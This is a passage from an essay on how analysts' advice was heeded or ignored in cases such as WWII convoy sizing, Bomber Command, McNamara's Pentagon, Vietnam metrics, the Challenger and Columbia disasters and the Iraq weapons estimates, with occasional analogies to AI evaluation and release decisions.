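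A larger convoy is slightly easier to find because more ships make more smoke and noise. The American analysts assumed that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships, so doubling the convoy would raise the chance of detection by about 26%. If nothing else changed, the loss rate would fall to 63% of its previous level (1.26/2) instead of to half. In the records, larger convoys weren't attacked noticeably more often.

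Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, and escorts guard its perimeter against U-boats. If a square convoy doubles its number of ships at the same spacing, its area doubles but its perimeter grows by only 41%. So if the Navy merges two 40-ship convoys with six escorts each, each of the 12 escorts has about 30% less perimeter to guard. This helps because U-boats attacking in groups sank an average of 0.88 ships each when a convoy had one to four escorts, but only 0.34 when it had ten to 15.

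Adding more columns of ships to a convoy hardly helped a U-boat that was already in position, because a torpedo fired from the side could cross only three or four columns before it ran out of range.

Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* points out that larger convoys were generally slower and crowded the ports. In one example from American analysts, moving from 30-ship to 90-ship convoys added five days in port to a 25-day cycle. That would cut the fleet's carrying capacity by about a sixth, as much as if the enemy had sunk a sixth of the ships. The same analysts calculated that the choice between convoys and ships sailing alone depended on how long the war would last. Convoyed ships on the US coast carried only 69% as much cargo as they could have sailing alone, but the analysts assumed that they would be lost at a rate of 4% a month at sea, compared with 20% for ships sailing alone. Convoys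 would therefore overtake ships sailing alone in total cargo delivered after six or seven months. The analysts leaned towards convoys partly because leaving ships unprotected in a long war seemed a worse mistake than protecting them unnecessarily in a short one.

The Admiralty accepted larger convoys in the spring of 1943, more than a year after Blackett arrived. Much of the delay came before he made any recommendation, because nobody had asked him about convoy size. Blackett observed that his groups mostly found the vital problems themselves rather than receiving them from the operational staffs. Action could be fast once an analyst had raised a problem. The Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research* reports that the American group's work usually took one or two months from start to implementation, and lists large convoys among the quick responses.

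Several things helped to persuade the Admiralty. The statistics showed a clear pattern, although the American analysts admitted that there were too few sinkings to put the result beyond doubt. After Blackett had seen the pattern, another analyst supplied the geometrical argument, which made it less likely that the pattern was due to chance. Before finalising the recommendation, Blackett also tested his own confidence by asking which size of convoy he would choose if his children had to sail to America. He was also a former naval officer whom the admirals respected.

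A correct argument might not have been enough. In 1918 Appleyard, a naval reservist who was an electrical engineer in civilian life, worked out a mathematical analysis of convoy defence. The Navy printed his analysis but ignored it, and a historian found it in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War, according to The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*.

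### What Bomber Command did with its analysts

Dyson arrived at Bomber Command in July 1943. Its commander, Sir Arthur Harris, believed that bombing cities could defeat Germany without an invasion. The command lost about 5% of its bombers on a typical operation, and only about a quarter of crews survived a tour of 30.

The Command told crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations. Dyson tested this by comparing crews on the same operation, since experienced and new crews might otherwise have flown different aircraft to different targets. He calculated how many losses to expect if experience made no difference, then added up the gaps between expected and actual losses. He found that experience made no difference. The Command never accepted this, because the promise of better odds was important for morale.

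The finding that skill didn't help was also a clue that something was killing crews before they could react. German fighters with upward-pointing guns were attacking from below, where the crews couldn't see them. The analysts learned of this too late to act, and Dyson blames himself and his section for not pursuing their result.

Dyson and his boss, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber. They expected the lighter aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and need five men instead of seven, so fewer men would die when a bomber was lost. Gunners rarely saw the fighters that shot them down, so the turrets seemed to offer little protection. But the proposal went against the popular image of gunners defending their comrades. According to Dyson, Dickins never had the courage to press it with Harris.

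Dyson writes that Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice". An AI evaluation team does something similar when it reports a score without saying whether the company should release the model. The decision owner then has to interpret the score, and an uncomfortable result can be ignored without anyone having to reject it.

Access was also worse. The Command disliked having civilians wander around its squadrons, so most of the analysts stayed at headquarters. Only one member of Dyson's group, an expert on a navigation system, spent most of his time with a squadron, and he helped plan a successful deception for the Normandy landings.

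Dyson's story is one man's memory after 60 years, and he was too junior to attend the conversations between Dickins and Harris. Nobody tested the turret proposal, so the lives it might have saved are speculative. The section also did much useful work within the existing strategy. The chapter list of *Operational Research in Bomber Command* includes bombing accuracy, navigation and the planning of operations, and Dyson measured the brightness of the night sky to help plan safer routes. But in the recorded interview *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, he argues that the Command needed someone to say its basic strategy was wrong, and that nobody did.

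Harris changed his approach only after heavy losses. Between November 1943 and March 1944, his command lost 492 bombers and more than 3,000 aircrew in 16 attacks on Berlin, while the city's industrial production kept rising. A week after the last of these attacks, it lost 94 of the 795 aircraft it sent to Nuremberg, and Dyson says everyone could then see that such losses were unsustainable.

### Why was some advice ignored?

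Dickins was scientific adviser to his commander-in-chief, just as Blackett had been at Coastal Command, so the formal reporting line doesn't explain the difference. Blackett was a world-renowned scientist with a university job to return to, who could threaten to resign if a commander ignored him. Dickins couldn't safely disagree, because he was a civil servant whose career depended on Harris, and Harris had no respect for him.

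But Blackett's standing wasn't always enough to get his advice adopted. He and Williams also advised on where Britain's long-range bombers would do most good, and wanted more of them hunting U-boats, including in the Bay of Biscay. McCue writes that this analysis failed to win support. Air Marshal John Slessor objected that nobody could forecast a battle "by doing sums". Britain came close to the right allocation only because the Americans insisted on it for aircraft they had built. Blackett was as respected and careful as before, but convoy size had been largely the Navy's own decision, whereas moving bombers to the Atlantic meant taking them from another command and from a strategy the government had already chosen.

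The dispute over that strategy reached the prime minister. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's personal scientific adviser, had his own statistical section and easy access to Churchill. In March 1942 he calculated that bombing could make about a third of Germany's population homeless. Sir Henry Tizard, who had led the scientific committee behind Britain's radar defences, thought the estimate of destruction was about five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high. C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant, made the quarrel famous in lectures in 1960. He said that a survey after the war found the estimate ten times too high.

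Cherwell, the adviser closest to the decision owner, won the dispute, so access doesn't guarantee good advice. Intelligence agencies have long argued about how close to policymakers their analysts should be. But a smaller estimate from Cherwell might not have changed the decision. The government had ordered the RAF to concentrate on German cities in February 1942, the month before he wrote, so he was defending a policy already under way. Tizard had to overturn that policy, which is much harder than correcting an estimate. Britain also had few other ways to attack Germany at the time.

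Strategy also doesn't explain why the Command kept the turrets, since removing them wouldn't have threatened the bombing campaign and would have helped it if Smeed and Dyson were right. The obstacles were the Command's beliefs about its gunners and an adviser who didn't dare to challenge those beliefs. So an adviser's independence seems to matter most for findings that a commander could accept without giving up the plan. When a finding threatens the plan, even a strong adviser probably needs an ally with power of their own, as Blackett had in the Americans. An AI developer could add a monitor without giving up its plan, much as commanders could change the depth setting on depth charges. Advice to stop training a flagship model would threaten the developer's plan, much as advice to take bombers away threatened the bombing campaign.

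### Analysts with power over the budget

In the 1960s the Pentagon gave analysts much more power. Robert McNamara, who became US Secretary of Defense in 1961, recruited young civilians from RAND, a research institute that had worked for the Air Force, to make defence decisions more rational. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that people called them the "Whiz Kids". One of them, the economist Alain Enthoven, became Deputy Comptroller for Systems Analysis in 1961 and an assistant secretary in 1965, according to his 1968 interview, *Oral History Transcript*.

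The comptroller's office controlled the budget. When the Army, Navy or Air Force asked for a new weapon, Enthoven's analysts compared it with other ways of doing the same job, including a rival service's, and gave McNamara their own recommendation. The services could argue, but they had to respond to the analysts' figures to get their money, whereas wartime analysts had depended on a commander choosing to listen.

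Nuclear planning shows how the work was divided. The Pentagon's criterion was the ability to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry after a Soviet attack. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described this criterion as a judgement by the Secretary of Defense, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. No calculation could show that 25% was enough to deter a war. Once McNamara had chosen the figure, analysts could calculate how many weapons it required and question requests for more. A capability threshold for AI works in much the same way.

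Many officers resented this. They had spent careers learning about war and now had to justify themselves to economists who had never commanded anything. They also suspected that McNamara used the analysis as cover for cuts he already wanted. The analysts could reply that the services had interests too, since each wanted its own programmes. Both complaints had some force. The office had few allies to protect it from the services if a later Secretary lost interest, and its dependence on McNamara made the officers' suspicion harder to answer.

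The power of Enthoven's office was also limited to the budget. The president, the military commanders and the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the Vietnam War. The office analysed the war at length, and a collection of its reports published by its successor office, OASD(PA&E) (1975), runs to 2,793 pages. In 1967 Enthoven advised McNamara against sending some 200,000 more troops. He argued that the enemy started most of the fighting and could limit its losses by fighting less, so extra American troops wouldn't wear it down much faster. President Lyndon Johnson sent far fewer troops than the generals had asked for, but the strategy of wearing the enemy down continued.

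### Body counts and hamlet ratings

Vietnam had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so commanders measured that strategy's progress by counting enemy dead. The units that had done the fighting made the counts, often in places they couldn't search properly, and a high count helped an officer's reputation and career. Units could add bodies that the enemy had supposedly carried away, count the same body twice or report dead civilians as soldiers. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and about six in ten said that the counts were often inflated. Even an accurate count wouldn't have shown whether the enemy could replace its losses.

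The figures for American deaths were much better. *The War in Numbers* judges the weekly, monthly and yearly totals of Americans killed in combat quite accurate. The daily figures were seriously wrong because the office that compiled them counted only the deaths whose paperwork had arrived. Each American death involved a named person and an official report, and no unit benefited from changing the total.

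The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, relied on American advisers to grade the districts they had been sent to improve. Every month they graded thousands of South Vietnamese hamlets on security and development, from A for the safest to E, with a separate grade for those under enemy control. If the grades rose during an adviser's tour, he seemed to be succeeding, and if they fell, he had to explain why. He could favour the higher grade in doubtful cases without telling an obvious lie, and thousands of such choices could make the whole country look safer.

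In 1970 the Americans changed the system so that advisers answered specific factual questions and a computer turned the answers into grades, using weights the advisers didn't know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, though advisers could still slant their answers. AI developers face a similar difficulty when a team's launch depends on a test that the team itself runs. Keeping the questions secret from the people who train the model solves only part of the problem.

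Enthoven and Smith's 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?*, responded to critics of the Vietnam War, who often blamed McNamara's faith in numbers. Time's *Too Little McNamara?* called the book a strong case for the McNamara Pentagon. Enthoven and Smith argued that their office had no major role in Vietnam and that the war suffered from too little independent analysis. Washington had plenty of statistics, but few people with the authority to ask whether the operations they described were achieving anything. They also defended analysis more generally because it exposes assumptions to challenge, whereas an appeal to military experience hides them.

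They were defending their own record, but the 1967 advice on troops supports them, since it used data from the war to argue against the strategy whose progress the body counts were meant to measure. Their defence of McNamara is less convincing. He had taught the Pentagon that arguments with numbers win, so officers who wanted more troops or a promotion had good reason to supply them.

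## Why did NASA go ahead despite its engineers' warnings?

On the evening of January 27, 1986, the engineers who built the space shuttle's boosters advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold weather forecast for the next morning. They pressed their case, unlike the head of the analysts at Bomber Command, who never pressed his team's most unwelcome proposal with his commander. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

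Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against hot gas, the second as a backup for the first. Gas leaked through one of these joints in Challenger's right booster.

Thiokol certified its boosters to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Those managers reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme. Aldrich reported to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters, and Moore was responsible for the launch decision. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which questioned most of the people involved and published long extracts from their testimony.

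### The teleconference

Thiokol's engineers learned in the early afternoon that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, asked the engineers for charts and a recommended launch temperature. He said it should be an engineering decision, not a management one. After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, and he suggested warning Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

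The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 participants. Thiokol had faxed about 14 charts, some of them handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, explained that cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly into the gap it has to fill. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. Speed mattered because after about 0.17 seconds the pressure in the booster bent the joint open, which made the backup ring less likely to seal. Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature in 1985 by squeezing a ring and then widening the gap. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

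Boisjoly also described the January 1985 launch at 53°F, when hot gas got past a primary ring and left jet-black grease around almost a third of the joint. Someone replied that gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly said the damage on the cold flight had been much worse. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

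Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, argued that nothing in the charts changed the reasons for accepting earlier flights. He objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and said that NASA might not launch until April under such a rule. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

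At this point Thiokol could probably have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation against launching. Instead its programme manager, Joe Kilminster, asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted 30. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the photographs and sketches again until they realised that nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the evidence on temperature was inconclusive and that Thiokol recommended launching. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke.

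### Who had to prove what

Lund later testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the reversal until several days later.

Everyone could agree that the data were inconclusive, so NASA would wait if Thiokol had to show that the launch was safe, and go ahead if Thiokol had to show that it was dangerous. The second standard was impossible to meet. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all of Challenger's joints would fail would have been wrong, because five of them had held.

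NASA's managers had some evidence to support them. An O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test device and not a real joint. Mason said tests in which rings sealed with an eighth of an inch cut away also came up in the private discussion. But those tests were about damaged rings, and the engineers were worried about rings that moved too slowly. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him.

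### The flights that were missing from the comparison

Much of the argument about temperature came down to two damaged flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the managers had compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had damage in the type of joint that failed, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. That list shows no obvious pattern. But to tell whether cold makes damage more likely, one also needs to know how many cold and warm flights came back without any. The commission's records give these totals, leaving out one warm flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them:

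| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

All four of the cold flights had damage, compared with 16% of the warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights out of 23 would include the four coldest is 35 in 8,855, or 0.4%.

A change in NASA's leak tests could also explain the damage on cold flights. In early 1984 NASA raised the air pressure it used to check these joints for leaks, and the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings. All four cold flights came after the change. But of the 15 flights after the change, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the link with temperature remains, though the evidence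 for it is somewhat weaker.

The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a fuller analysis in 1989. They used data from flights before the Challenger accident to fit a curve relating the chance of damage to temperature. They then estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, and at least 2% at 60°F. The University of Waterloo has used the paper's introduction to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

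If these figures are right, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by 11 percentage points, from 13% to 2%. The delay would have been worth it if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as waiting. The 13% is uncertain because 31°F was 22 degrees colder than any previous launch, so the curve had to be extended that far beyond the data.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

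Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued in his book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. According to Vice, he objected that their charts ordered O-ring performance by launch date instead of by temperature. Tufte drew a graph ordered by temperature, and AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* claims that this graph would have saved the astronauts.

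Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers had done what their profession required. They had warned that the forecast temperature was far outside their experience, and they had asked for the data needed to explain the 1985 damage but had not received it. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the testimony supports him on both points.

Tufte's graph would have answered the objection about the 75°F launch. NASA officials said afterwards that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, and the graph's complete comparison would have made that harder to say. It might also have helped Lund, who looked for proof and found none. But the original charts had already persuaded Thiokol to recommend against launching, and Hardy had said he would respect that. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation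 without asking the engineers for a better argument, so AskTog's certainty that one slide would have changed the outcome isn't justified.

### How damage became acceptable

The original designers assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one. When more damage appeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion couldn't exceed 0.090 inches. Tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%.

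In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches. The calculation had assumed that the ring would seal, but it never did. Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve the problem or justify each flight. He then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's.

*NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by Aerossurance, discusses a study in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol took this as evidence that they could tolerate that much damage. Similar damage on the next flight then seemed normal, and only something worse would raise concern. Vaughan argued that people mostly followed the procedures and believed their own reasoning, contrary to the popular view that managers knowingly broke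 the rules to keep to the schedule.

The engineers took part as well. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable flying within the range of past experience. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, asked for the O-ring problem to be closed in NASA's tracking system while he was still working on a fix. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it."

Surviving a few flights with damage is weak evidence of safety. Seven safe returns with damaged joints rule out only failure rates above 35% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation used earlier for 50 failed attempts.

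Feynman found similar overconfidence about the whole shuttle. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one shuttle. The 24 flights before Challenger could rule out only a loss rate above 12%, so they couldn't show which estimate was closer. Calculating the risk from component failure rates might have helped, but NASA's risk assessments for the whole shuttle were all qualitative, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

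### What the people at the top heard

On February 8, 1985, after the 53°F launch, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperatures made it more likely that gas would get past a ring. It called the condition undesirable but acceptable. Thirteen days later, the headquarters review received a single reference to the damage, which described it as acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy". The reference omitted the effect of temperature and the fact that, since 1982, NASA had warned in its own list of critical parts that the backup ring might not work.

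The same thing happened much faster on the night before the launch. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, and didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, who had no formal part in the launch decision, that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

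### Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and had two weeks to work out how bad the damage was. On February 1, hot air entered the damaged wing during re-entry and destroyed the shuttle, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's history and culture as to the foam.

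NASA required that the tank not shed foam that could hit the shuttle. Foam had come off on most flights anyway, but because the shuttles it hit had returned, managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem.

The engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula based on tests with small debris. Their own briefing slide listed the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. Crater was also designed for the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the foam had hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing. When Crater predicted serious damage to tiles, the engineers discounted the result because the formula had overestimated damage from small debris. In findings that Spaceflight Now published, the board later judged Crater inadequate for this purpose.

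The slide had a reassuring title about the "conservatism" of the test data. The warning that the foam was far outside the tested range came at the bottom. In a spoken summary, mission managers heard that there was no safety-of-flight issue.

Photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes could have reduced the uncertainty. The board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the text on Spaceflight Now. Managers cancelled the requests after failing to find a formal requirement for the pictures. The engineers therefore had to show that the damage might be serious before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it. The pictures could have changed what NASA did, since the board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had known about the damage early enough.

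### An authority outside the schedule

Mulloy had imposed the launch constraint and could waive it, and he was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly. The Columbia board wanted to separate those jobs. It proposed an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly and have sole power to waive a requirement. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

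NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it then moved much of the authority to the engineering departments of its field centres. These departments were outside the projects' chain of command, but the separation was weaker than the board had proposed.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because it might lose more foam. Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove that he was right. But Griffin knew about the objections and answered for his decision publicly, whereas Moore hadn't known about the objections to the 1986 launch.

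### Would anyone have noticed at the time?

A warning looks clearer once people know it came true. Engineers also had doubts before many successful flights, but nobody has counted those cases. A fairer test of each explanation is whether it rests on evidence from before the accident and whether the same pattern appears in cases where no harm followed.

A second dispute, on the morning of Challenger's launch, also suggests that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe launch with so much ice on the pad. NASA's managers didn't take this as an objection and went ahead. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought NASA seemed to be asking Rockwell to prove that the launch was unsafe, though it also called Rockwell's advice ambiguous. The ice played no part in the accident, so the commission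 wasn't inferring this reversal from the disaster.

People on the call could also have examined the missing flights at the time. The records existed, and the call was already about temperature, so nobody had to guess which variable to examine. The dividing line between 63°F and 66°F is less reliable, because the commission chose it afterwards. However, the pattern is similar for air temperature. The commission found damage on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every colder one, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

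Documents from 1985 show that caveats were disappearing, but it's less clear that restoring them would have stopped the launch. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced his answer. A detailed briefing to headquarters in August 1985 covered every case of O-ring damage but concluded that flying was safe, and the flights continued. The comparison is imperfect because the briefing's conclusions didn't mention cold weather.

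Normalisation of deviance is the hardest of these explanations to separate from hindsight. Anyone who operates complicated machines has to accept some anomalies, and most turn out to be harmless. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a joint failure could cost lives, but other engineers may have written equally worried memos about parts that never failed. The erosion limit is better evidence. Thiokol had predicted a maximum of 0.090 inches before it found a ring with 0.171 inches missing, and NASA kept flying with an explanation it devised afterwards. Anyone could have noticed this in June 1985 without knowing what would happen to Challenger. Outsiders can make the same check when an AI developer releases a model despite doubts, if the developer published its limits before the tests.

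## How do analysts come to tell decision-makers what they want to hear?

Thiokol's managers had to overrule their engineers to give NASA the recommendation it wanted. Often, though, analysts arrive at the answer decision-makers want on their own. American intelligence officers have argued since the 1940s about whether keeping analysts at a distance from decision-makers prevents this or only makes the analysts less useful.

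### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, helped run the research branch of America's wartime intelligence service. In 1945 the branch moved to the State Department, which scattered its staff among the regional bureaus to work directly for policymakers. Kent resigned, and in 1949 he published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992) calls it probably the most influential book ever written on American intelligence analysis.

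Kent expected that if analysts worked for policymakers, their bosses would use them as extra operational staff or overload them with trivial questions, and research standards would slip. He thought good management could fix much of this. But he saw no fix for analysts who slant their findings towards what the boss hopes or fears, so he wanted them in a separate organisation. He also thought intelligence was useless if policymakers ignored it, and conceded that being too far from policy was a greater danger than being too close. So analysts had to keep pressing policymakers to say what they needed to know. If policymakers asked, analysts could compare courses of action, but "without indicating choice".

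Willmoore Kendall, a political theorist who had briefly headed the Latin American branch of the CIA's forerunner, reviewed the book that year in *The Function of Intelligence*. He objected that Kent's analysts would treat the future as a tape already printed inside a machine and see their job as reading it out to the planners. Kendall thought they should identify what the United States could change. For example, he saw little use in a forecast that General de Gaulle would take power in six months, and wanted analysts to say which factors would decide whether de Gaulle took power and how outsiders could influence them.

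That kind of advice requires knowing what one's own government might do. Kendall complained that Kent's analysts could not research the United States, so their reports considered only current American policy. He also thought analysts should inform the politicians who answered to voters, whereas Kent's analysts wrote mostly for officials who planned policy.

An AI evaluation team that followed Kent would report how likely a model is to exceed a capability threshold, and would compare possible safeguards if the leadership asked. A team that followed Kendall would volunteer which safeguards or access limits would lower the risk, and by how much. That is closer to the calculation a decision owner needs, but it gives the analysts a stake in a particular plan, which Kent feared.

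War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* presents Kent and Kendall as having defined the postwar argument over intelligence. Davis, who served under Kent at the CIA, found too little evidence of a real debate between them and thinks Kendall was nearly a lone critic. But CIA practice has moved between their positions. President Eisenhower held regular policy meetings, and the agency's estimates went into the briefing books. Kennedy worked less formally, and analysts often missed the chance to inform a decision. Kent himself grew more wary of contact, and warned a colleague that analysts who spent time with policymakers would "begin to serve power rather than truth". In the 1980s Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis, pushed for closer contact. He complained that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and some of them cited Kent in reply.

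### The estimates of Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Senators had asked for it before a vote on authorising war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The estimate was wrong even though the CIA had the independence from policy departments that Kent wanted and agencies could formally dissent in it. The State Department's intelligence bureau did dissent, saying that the evidence for a revived nuclear programme was inadequate.

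In 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that most of the major judgements about Iraq's weapons programmes were unsupported by the intelligence reports or stronger than the reports justified. It blamed analysts' shared presumption that these programmes were active. Analysts read ambiguous evidence as confirmation, and when they found nothing, they often took that as a sign of concealment. On that reasoning, no search could have changed their minds. If a search is as likely to find nothing when a country is hiding weapons as when it has none, then finding nothing doesn't change the odds that the country has weapons.

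The committee also criticised what it called layering, in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the old ones. If a conclusion needs three independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, there is only a 51% chance that all three hold. An analyst who treats each assumption as settled will report the conclusion as a fact.

Lord Butler's review of British intelligence on Iraq, also published in 2004, suggested another source of bias. Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War, and Butler thought they had overreacted to that mistake. AI evaluators could also overcorrect after missing a dangerous ability or raising an expensive false alarm.

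None of the inquiries found that officials had ordered or forced analysts to change their conclusions about weapons. The Senate committee found no evidence of coercion or pressure, and Butler found no deliberate distortion in Britain's formal assessments. President George W. Bush's commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, reported in 2005 that analysts had uniformly denied altering a judgement for political reasons. But it added that they had worked in an environment that discouraged scepticism about the accepted view.

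These findings don't rule out influence that nobody would call pressure. The denials are also weaker evidence than they seem, because an analyst who admits to bending under pressure admits to professional failure. Three Democratic members of the Senate committee disagreed with its finding, citing the CIA ombudsman who heard complaints of politicised analysis. He said the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than anything he had seen in 32 years.

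Much of that pressure came through questions, especially about whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, found in a review that steady, heavy requests on this subject had created significant pressure to find a link. Yet the CIA largely resisted on this question, reporting contacts but no established formal relationship, and the Senate committee judged that reasonable. Some analysts said the repeated questions had led them to reports they had overlooked.

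So the agencies did better on the question policymakers pressed hardest than on the weapons, where hardly anyone challenged them. Repeated questions are probably most dangerous when they all favor the same conclusion. Paul Pillar, who had been the senior intelligence officer for the region, argued in 2006 that an administration can skew the overall picture just by choosing what to ask about. A hundred accurate papers on possible links to al-Qaeda and none on what would follow an invasion will make the links seem important.

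### Caveats and silence

The Senate committee published an email that shows how an analyst's doubts can have no effect even if no one forbids them. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball. In February 2003, shortly before Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations, the only American intelligence official who had met Curveball questioned his reliability. In the email, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that the people in charge probably weren't interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about.

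The manager acted on a guess about what his superiors wanted, not on an order, and so they never had to refuse to listen. This makes self-censorship hard to detect, because an investigator will find no order and the superiors can truthfully say that nobody raised the problem with them. The manager may have been right about the war, but Powell could still have dropped the laboratories from his speech.

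Analysts make such guesses more cautiously when their careers are at risk. Robb and Silberman reported that CIA analysts who pressed for a reassessment of Curveball after the invasion had to leave their unit. Their colleagues would have learned from this that pressing for a reassessment could hurt their own careers.

Qualifications also disappeared when the agencies wrote for the public. In the classified American estimate, the agencies admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile, then guessed its size. The public version kept a guess of a few hundred tons but dropped the admission. It also changed many statements from "we judge that Iraq has" to "Iraq has". Butler found that the British government's published dossier left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. In both countries, officials were by then using the assessments to persuade as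 well as inform. A developer's launch announcement is also meant to do both, so it will probably contain fewer caveats than the evaluators' own report.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had prices and formulas to work with, but these left plenty of room for choice, as the ambiguous reports on Iraq had. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits, and a team in London traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies will default. The team's positions grew so large that other traders called one of its members the London Whale. In 2012 the positions lost more than $6 billion.

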